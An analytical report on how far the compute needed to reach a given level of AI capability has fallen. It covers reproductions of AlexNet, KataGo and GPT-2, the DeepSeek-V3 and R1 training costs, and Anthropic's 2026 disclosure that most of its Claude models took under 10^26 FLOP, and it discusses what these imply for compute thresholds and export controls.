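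The study could be wrong in either direction. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that companies also spend research compute on synthetic data and on models they never release. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. The study also leaves out post-training and any methods the leading companies have kept secret.

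A few methods account for most of the progress, so half of the methods may not account for half of it. Josephson therefore expects export controls to slow progress by making the biggest breakthroughs harder to find and confirm. But the transformer is the biggest breakthrough on the list, and its inventors needed only eight GPUs. Davidson argues that researchers can often use small experiments to predict what will work in large ones. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

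Research is taking more compute, which supports Josephson. The FLOP used to develop a new method grew about 2.5x a year, excluding methods that took almost no computation. Barnett expects the typical new method in 2028 to take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop if the trends continue. A compute limit that would have had little effect on research in 2020 could then slow it noticeably.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the opposite view to Barnett's and models research as if only compute mattered:

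dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate g, algorithms eventually improve at the rate λg/β. If experiment compute stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly. The model leaves out researchers, partly for simplicity, so it describes what would happen if compute were the bottleneck but isn't evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

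### Faster research at Anthropic

By 2026, AI was doing much of the researchers' work at the leading companies, which made it harder to tell how much progress depended on chips. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic that year, interviewing staff and examining internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

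The doubling is uncertain. The estimate comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4x. Such indices can also show a change that isn't there. Ho and colleagues tested a simple detection method on artificial data with a constant trend, and it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

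Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if training compute doesn't grow any faster, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Improving methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times faster. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

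In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the research compute grows too. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, they can think of and code ten times as many experiments, so the company has a strong reason to give them ten times the compute. Ten times as much labour and compute makes progress ten times faster, whereas the extra labour alone would make it only about 3.5 times faster (10^0.55). On this view, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

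Tadepalli's split assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity. If chips were too scarce or too expensive for that, AI accounts for more of the speed-up. The two figures also measure slightly different things. AI may be the reason Anthropic could use so much more research compute, even if the compute was then essential. A regulator needs to know what would happen if the compute were unavailable, and Tadepalli argues that the result favours restricting it. In the example above, freezing research compute would cut the speed-up from 10x to 3.5x, which would slow research a lot but not come close to halting it. The AI doing the research also runs on chips, so a limit on a company's total compute would reduce its AI labour as well as its experiments.

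nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024, suggests that the acceleration may have little to do with AI researchers. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so it may simply have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, though it couldn't separate reinforcement learning from other changes made at the same time. METR itself thought that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025 than they did a year later.

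If Cotra is right, the compute requirement may be falling much faster inside Anthropic than it has historically. Methods that used to improve 3x a year would improve 16x to 27x a year if they advanced 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders wouldn't get those gains immediately. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". How soon a small cluster benefits therefore depends on how fast companies find new methods and how long they can keep them secret.

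## What it now costs to repeat landmark AI results

The rates of progress above come from curves fitted to many models. A simpler approach is to measure how much less it costs to match the score of one famous result years later. Researchers and hobbyists have done this for image recognition, the board game Go and an early language model, and have published their methods.

### Image recognition

In 2012 AlexNet recognised objects in photographs better than any earlier system. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the study behind Cotra's forecast, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how little compute later networks needed to match it. They trained each network until its five best guesses included the right answer for 79.1% of the photographs, as AlexNet's had.

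AlexNet took about 3 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that score. In 2019 EfficientNet-b0 took 6 × 10^15, which is 44 times less. It needed 4 passes over the photographs instead of 90, and about half as many operations for each photograph. (These totals follow from the paper's counts of passes and operations. Its appendix labels them in a unit that would make both about 86 times larger.)

The exact factor depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 passes, and stopping there would have made the gain 30x. But the later networks were designed for higher scores, so tuning them to match AlexNet's could only increase the gain.

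The price of repeating a result can fall much faster than the compute it needs. Entrants in the DAWNBench contest cut the price of training a network to the level of ResNet-50, a stronger image program, from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold drop. But Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach that level fell only 10-fold in four years. Most of the saving therefore probably came from cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of them.

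### Go

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Its main run used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's copy, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, around one-fiftieth of what ELF used.

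An H100's peak speed is roughly eight times a V100's, so eight H100s could repeat the run in about eight days if they ran at the same fraction of peak speed as the V100s. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost less than $5,000.

KataGo won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF. It never played DeepMind's AlphaZero, so the comparison between them is indirect.

One of Wu's improvements gave the network more to learn from each game. AlphaZero learns only who won, which gives little indication of where the loser went wrong. KataGo also predicts which player will own each point on the board at the end, and comparing those predictions with the final board shows which area it misjudged.

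Wu removed the main improvements one at a time in shorter training runs. Their individual gains multiply to 9.1x. Improvements specific to Go account for a factor of 2.6, which leaves about 3.6x for methods that might work elsewhere. Wu suspects that the total gain is higher in longer runs, and that differences in engineering explain part of the remaining gap with ELF. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) calls KataGo its closest practical precedent, but warns that the best way to divide compute in Go may not be the best in chess.

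### GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, is the best-documented case for language models. Training its largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices and cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, matched its performance for $672 in 2024. In January 2026 he did so for $73 with nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models, as he describes in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*.

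The nanochat runs have to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The leaderboard in *nanochat* shows that the price had fallen to $48 by early March 2026, and RepoPilot lists an even faster run ten days later. The last price in the table is based on the assumption that eight H100s still cost $24 an hour.

| Date | Hardware and time | Cost | CORE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 devices, 168 hours | $43,000 | 0.2565 |
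| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 | 0.2585 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100s, 2.02 hours | $48 | 0.2571 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100s, 1.65 hours | $40 | Above 0.2565 |

Changing only the training text cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2019.

A separate contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, keeps the chips and training text fixed. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters) until it reaches a set loss. According to METR (2026), the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds) in March 2026, a 31-fold improvement. According to a message reposted by Backlist (2026), an AI-for-AI research project had cut it to 77 seconds by June.

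Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed outside the contest. METR attributes 6.7x to imported techniques, 3.0x to adaptations of existing work and only 1.6x to new inventions. An old result may therefore take much less compute to repeat than the last published attempt used, because nobody has yet applied the newer methods to it.

### Where the savings on GPT-2 came from

The cost of a training run depends on three things:

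cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per dollar × utilisation)

Better algorithms and data reduce the amount of compute needed to repeat a result. Cheaper chips and better use of them reduce the cost of that compute, but not the amount needed.

Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 processed 100 billion tokens during training. Training its 1.5 billion parameters on that many tokens would take about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The nanochat run used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A TPU v3 device had a peak speed of 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s and cost $8 an hour, while an H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and costs $3 an hour. Utilisation, the share of peak speed each run achieved, can be calculated from these figures and the running times.

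| | 2019 | January 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9 × 10^20 FLOP | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 22.5x |
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 6.3x |
| Utilisation | 11% | 46% | 4.1x |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | about 590x |

The price fell about 590-fold while the compute required fell only about 22-fold, so using price to measure compute would overstate the fall in compute by a factor of 26.

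The other two savings still help a hidden project. Cheaper chips let it buy a bigger cluster, and better utilisation lets it complete a larger run on the chips it has. Export controls can deny it the newer chips, but most of the saving doesn't depend on those chips. A run with 2019 hardware and 2026 methods would cost about $460 at 2019 prices, if the old chips could reach the same utilisation.

The least certain number is GPT-2's original training compute. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, thinks it could be three times higher or lower. At the low end, the saving would be 7.5x from algorithms and data and 12x from utilisation. At the high end, it would be 67x and 1.4x. The compute requirement would then have fallen by 1.3x to 1.8x a year over seven years.

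Gundlach made a similar split for Karpathy's $672 run in 2024, attributing about 10x to cheaper chips, 3x to fewer FLOP and a little over 2x to better utilisation. The 10x is probably too high, because it is based on an H100 speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice the usual 16-bit figure. With the usual figure, chips account for about 5.5x and utilisation for about 4x.

Some of the saving in FLOP came from repeating less training text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while newer runs mostly use each text once. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with more text of the same quality.

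### GPT-3

There is much less evidence about the cost of repeating GPT-3, which dates from 2020. In 2024 Karpathy estimated that training the version with 350 million parameters would cost about $2,000, according to Willison (2024). The full model has 175 billion parameters, 500 times as many, so training it by the same method would cost about $1 million if the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

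A calculation from the full model's training compute gives a similar answer. At 40% utilisation, 3 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 208,000 H100-hours, which cost $625,000 at $3 an hour. A cluster of 250 H100s would need 35 days.

Both figures are for repeating the 2020 training run on newer chips, without better algorithms. If the compute needed has fallen by only about 1.6x a year, as it did for GPT-2, matching GPT-3's abilities in 2026 would cost around $43,000. If it has fallen by 3x a year, the cost would be less than $1,000. These two estimates are extrapolations, whereas the GPT-2 figures come from a completed run that matched the original on the same test.

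### How soon small budgets caught up

A hobbyist could afford to train AlexNet from the start, since its creators used two gaming cards. A small laboratory could match the best copies of AlphaZero two years after the original, and by 2020 several people had used single GPUs to train Go programs to strong amateur level. A well-funded small laboratory could afford to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a hobbyist could about five years later. Within six years of GPT-3's release, and perhaps much sooner, a small company could afford to repeat it in full.

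A hobbyist's budget here means enough money to rent good chips for a few hours. Training at home is harder. *nanochat d24 base champion* describes an attempt that used a consumer card with 12 gigabytes of memory and reached only about 59% of GPT-2's CORE score.

### Why repeating is easier than discovering

Everyone who repeated these results knew that they were possible and roughly how to get them. That knowledge can save compute. Two months after its Dota program reached its final strength, OpenAI trained a new one from scratch to the same level with a fifth of the compute. Some of the original compute went to adapting to changes in the game during the ten months of training, but the second team also started with a finished design.

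The price of a final run also leaves out the work of finding the method. METR estimated in July 2026 that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun takes about $2,500 of human labour. If that had held throughout, the 31-fold speedup would have taken roughly $850,000 of labour, yet the resulting program trains the model for less than 60 cents. METR's estimate relies mainly on two interviews and an AI model's judgement of how much work each record took, so it could be far off, but the gap between the two costs is very large. The price of a final EfficientNet run likewise leaves out the automated search its designers used to find its structure.

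### Narrow tests and selected examples

Two models with the same score may differ in ways the test doesn't measure. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows that opponents built to exploit KataGo's weaknesses can beat it, even though it plays better than any human in ordinary games. A cheap language model can also score well because its training text happens to resemble the test. Gundlach raises this possibility for FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational text that Karpathy used, because the saving appeared on one test of common sense.

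These examples probably exaggerate the typical fall in compute. Hernandez and Brown studied only tasks that had attracted a lot of investment and on which researchers agreed there had been great progress. Contests such as the speedrun record only the ideas that succeeded. Even among successes, the pace varies widely. The compute needed for a fixed level of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years, compared with 44-fold in seven years for AlexNet.

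Reproductions can also understate how far compute requirements have fallen, because they measure only from the first time somebody achieves a result, and some of the largest reductions come before that. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari games, to AlphaGo's level in Go could have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo did. A regulator who waits for the first demonstration of a capability would miss these earlier reductions.

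### Whether frontier models will follow the same curve

All these models are tiny by current standards. GPT-2 took around 1/100,000 of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Karpathy found that settings that worked on small models didn't always work on larger ones, and Gundlach thinks some speedrun gains are tricks that help only at one scale.

But the largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found grow with scale, so the compute needed to match a frontier model may fall faster than it did for GPT-2.

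Forecasts for large models assume a faster fall in cost. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) projected that better chips and algorithms would together cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability about 1,000-fold in five years. The cost of training GPT-2 fell only 64-fold in its first five years.

If the compute requirement falls as slowly as it did for GPT-2, a project with a small cluster of 2,500 H100s has to wait about five years to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The wait is about two years if the requirement falls 3x a year, and about one year if it falls 10x a year.

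## Strong language models trained on modest budgets since 2024

Those waiting times come from trends in much smaller models. Since late 2024, several developers have released models close to the frontier and published enough detail to work out how much compute training took. The best documented is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models that year, and puts its training cost at $5.6 million.

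### The DeepSeek-V3 training run

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s and finished pretraining in less than two months. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, to comply with the American export rules of 2022. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

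| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These figures are consistent with each other. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2,664,000 chip-hours takes 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 34% of the peak 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large run. Anyone can download the model and check its size, but outsiders can't check how many tokens it was trained on. At the reported number of tokens, 2,500 H100s could repeat the run in 38 days, and 250 H100s could do it in just over a year. Even if DeepSeek used twice as many tokens as it reported, 2,500 H100s would need only 76 days.

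DeepSeek-V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024. Training Llama took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 11.5 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours. DeepSeek-V3 still matched or beat Llama on most tests. Llama was trained on nearly the same amount of text, about 15.6 trillion tokens, so almost all the difference in compute comes from the number of parameters used for each token, which is 405 billion for Llama and 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

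### Where the saving came from

Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture of experts, which Davidson gives as an example of a method that helps large runs most. Most of its layers divide the bulk of their parameters among 256 small networks called experts. For each token, a router picks the eight experts that best match it, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches. A shared expert also processes every token to capture general patterns. The other 248 experts require no computation for that token, but they hold knowledge that the model can use for other tokens.

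A router tends to favour a few experts, which then learn the most and receive still more tokens, while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relies mostly on a bias added to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

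These advances built on several years of earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google used mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and that the French company Mistral and DeepSeek both published work on it in January 2024.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. This roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory each number takes, but rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek was the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. Training with 8-bit numbers saves time and money, but it doesn't lower the compute requirement measured in FLOP, because the number of arithmetic steps stays the same.

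The 8-bit arithmetic didn't make DeepSeek's chips faster overall than Meta's. Llama's chip-hours work out at the same 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic. Mixture of experts probably slowed DeepSeek's chips, because they had to keep sending tokens to experts on other chips, and the H800's slower links made that worse. The export rules of 2022 had limited the speed of those links, but DeepSeek still trained efficiently by writing software that sends data while the chips are computing. DeepSeek says this hides nearly all of the delay.

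DeepSeek-V3's attention design saves memory. A language model stores a set of numbers for each earlier token and uses them to generate each new token. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these numbers into a much shorter list. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it probably makes reinforcement learning cheaper too, since slow memory is the main bottleneck there.

Another change gives the model more to learn from each text, much as KataGo's extra predictions did in Go. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one, and found that this improved its test scores. Better training text may also explain part of DeepSeek-V3's advantage over Llama. Outsiders can't measure this because DeepSeek hasn't published the text, but Patel and Han found that text contributed about three times as much as model design in their small runs.

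### What $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's price covers only the training run and excludes the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component to see how much it contributed.) Some of that work went into an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, where the company tested its attention design and its version of mixture of experts.

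The price also leaves out salaries, and it assumes that DeepSeek rented its chips at $2 an hour, although it used its own cluster. At around $30,000 each, the cluster's 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million before networking and buildings. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He couldn't confirm the number, but if it is right, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 4% of DeepSeek's chips.

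During the 5,000 hours of post-training, DeepSeek taught the model to reason partly by training it on text written by a separate reasoning model from its R1 series. The table doesn't include the compute used for that separate model.

These omissions matter less for a hidden project that only repeats the run from DeepSeek's report. Its real cost would be much closer to $5.6 million, though it would still need engineers who can write software like DeepSeek's. The simplest way to get an equally capable model is to download DeepSeek-V3.

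### DeepSeek-R1 and the cost of reasoning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can check which answers are right, and training favours those that did better than the group's average. This average replaces the critic, a second large network that earlier methods usually trained to predict how well an answer would score. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists removing the critic among the methods that made open models more efficient.

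DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning to post-train a first version, R1-Zero. During this training, the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 16% to 71%. For the full R1, DeepSeek began with a small set of worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It then had the model write many answers, kept the good ones as further training examples, and finished with reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as o1, which OpenAI had released in full the month before.

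DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning and preparing the examples took 147,000 H800-hours, worth $294,000 at the same rental price. That is 5% of the GPU time it spent training DeepSeek-V3. The $5.6 million that newspapers often gave as the cost of R1 was the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on.

A developer has to pay for pretraining only once. *Assembly of Experts* counts six models that DeepSeek released on the DeepSeek-V3 design between December 2024 and May 2025, including one for writing computer-checked mathematical proofs.

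### Other models at about the same compute

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot used a new optimiser, the rule that sets how much each parameter changes after a batch of text. The forum comment estimates that Muon, the method it builds on, roughly doubles efficiency by itself. Moonshot also had a language model rewrite texts about facts and mathematics so that Kimi K2 could train on the same material several times in different words, which worked better than repeating the original text.

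OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed in August 2025. It has 117 billion parameters, of which it uses only 5 billion per token. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours of training, which would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The true figure is lower if much of that time went on reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently.

The cheapest model in this group, s1, still depended on a large training run. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built it from Qwen2.5-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba that had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or about 350,000 times as much compute as the researchers added. They trained it further on just 1,000 questions, with worked answers from one of Google's reasoning models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and would cost about $20 in chip time.

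The table compares these models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry where random guessing scores 25%. The last column gives the score of a leading closed model from the same period.

| Model | Released | Training compute | GPQA Diamond | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 51% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59% |
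| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 59% | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, plus at most 2 × 10^23 | 72% | o1, 76% |
| s1 | Early 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, plus 10^19 | 60% | o1, 76% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 75% | o3, 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 80% | o3, 83% |

Training each model after Llama took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, yet the best score rose from 59% to 80% in eight months. A cluster of about 800 H100s could do that much computation in 116 days, and its servers would draw around one megawatt.

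The scores probably overstate the improvement. Developers tuned the later models much more heavily for questions with a checkable answer, and R1 and gpt-oss-120b produce long chains of reasoning before they reply. OpenAI also had much stronger models to help it build gpt-oss-120b. A project without access to such models might need more compute to get the same result.

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were somewhat larger. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February, uses 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which 2,500 H100s could perform in 79 days. Its successor, GLM-5.3, may have taken more compute. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on an index of hacking ability, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

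### Anthropic's disclosure

All these models trailed the frontier, though only by months. For the frontier itself, Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan published the figure, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced it on X the same day. McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute, and that many of the models had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

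McCandlish wanted to correct the belief that compute is a good measure of AI progress. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. He acknowledged that Anthropic would give up some competitive advantage by publishing the figure. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures, so the disclosed figure may not be typical of OpenAI or Google. Anthropic has used the disclosure to argue for a lower legal compute threshold.

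机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

### What Anthropic didn't say

Anthropic gave no figures for individual models. It sells models in several sizes, from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, and counting the smaller ones makes it easier for "most" to be under 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's claim that some of the models under that threshold advanced the frontier is more informative, but the company didn't say which ones.

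In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov argued that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thought the models below that threshold were probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest released models of late 2026 may all have exceeded it.

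The figure also depends on how Anthropic counts the compute used to train and run other models whose outputs it trains on. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. If so, a small training run could produce Opus 4.8 only because a bigger one had come first, as with s1. Developers also use compute when they have existing models write training text. A hidden project could avoid needing this extra compute only if it had access to a strong model of its own.

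### How outsiders overestimated

Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP each to train. Outsiders base such guesses on what a company charges for its model. They assume a profit margin and a level of chip efficiency, and infer how many parameters the model uses per token. They then assume that the company trained it on the amount of text that makes best use of its compute. After the disclosure, Nesov revised several of these assumptions.

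| Opus 4 models | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

A model about 30% smaller, trained on half as many tokens per parameter, takes a quarter of the compute. But Nesov also now assumes that Anthropic trained with 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers, which gives fewer operations per chip-hour. He therefore only halved his hardware estimate, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

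Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the larger Fable 5.0 remains untested, because Anthropic's statement doesn't cover every model.

Errors like these also affect estimates of algorithmic progress. If a model took a quarter of the compute that researchers assumed, its methods were four times as efficient as they thought. Their estimate of the yearly rate of progress still holds if they overestimated the compute for older models by the same factor. But if the whole error built up over two years, efficiency grew each year by twice the factor they calculated.

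### Whether compute matters less than people thought

The history of large models gives Kaplan's view some support. Until GPT-4, each main GPT model took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to keep up that pace. OpenAI instead reversed the trend with GPT-5. GPT-4.5, its very large model of early 2025, had disappointed many people, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

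Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 177.4 on the company's index of overall ability. Fable 5.1, which belongs to a larger line of models and was released a month earlier, scored 174.6. Better methods seem to have made up for Opus's smaller size within weeks, but Anthropic hasn't said how much compute either model took, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

Anthropic nevertheless spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At $3 an hour, that costs around $210 million, or about 2% of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

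Much of the rest goes to answering customers' questions. But Kaplan also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training text and reinforcement learning. A limit on a company's total compute could therefore slow its progress, even where a limit on the size of single training runs would not.

### Whether efficiency helps the largest developers most

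Amodei had drawn a different lesson from DeepSeek in his essay. He argued that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the same amount or more to train a smarter model, because its value is so high. He concluded that a country with more chips stays ahead, and that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important.

Amodei also disputed that DeepSeek-V3 was unusually cheap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months before DeepSeek released its model. Amodei estimated that costs normally fall about 4x a year, so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. He thought DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat weaker and allowed another factor of two for that, so a cost about eight times lower would be on trend. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to $50 million, DeepSeek-V3 cost five to nine times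 less.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had long favoured export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But his comparison is fairer than the one with Llama, because Meta chose a simple dense design to keep training stable, and its run used far more compute than the best methods of 2024 required.

The two lessons are compatible. Suppose a new method makes every training run ten times more efficient. In four months, a company with 25,000 H100s can then train a model that used to take 10^27 FLOP, and a hidden project with 2,500 can train one that used to take 10^26. The company is still ten times ahead, which helps if the danger depends on who has the better AI. But the hidden project can now train models that used to need 25,000 chips, so Amodei's argument is no reason to worry less about dangers that depend on reaching a fixed level of ability.

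Large developers gain even more if new methods work best in large runs, as in Davidson's example of mixture of experts. But this gives regulators only limited reassurance, because DeepSeek-V3 got most of its saving from mixture of experts in a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is small enough for 2,500 H100s.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that this model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If that is right, the company still expects a run 15 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold to be worth the money. The results may eventually show whether Anthropic still benefits from much larger runs.

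### How closely the cheap models matched the frontier

DeepSeek-V3 beat leading models on some tests and trailed them on others. It outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on one set of mathematics problems and scored highest on competitive programming among the models DeepSeek compared. It answered fewer factual questions correctly in English than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more in Chinese. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults, it solved 42% of the problems, compared with 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek describes its model as only slightly behind on engineering tasks.

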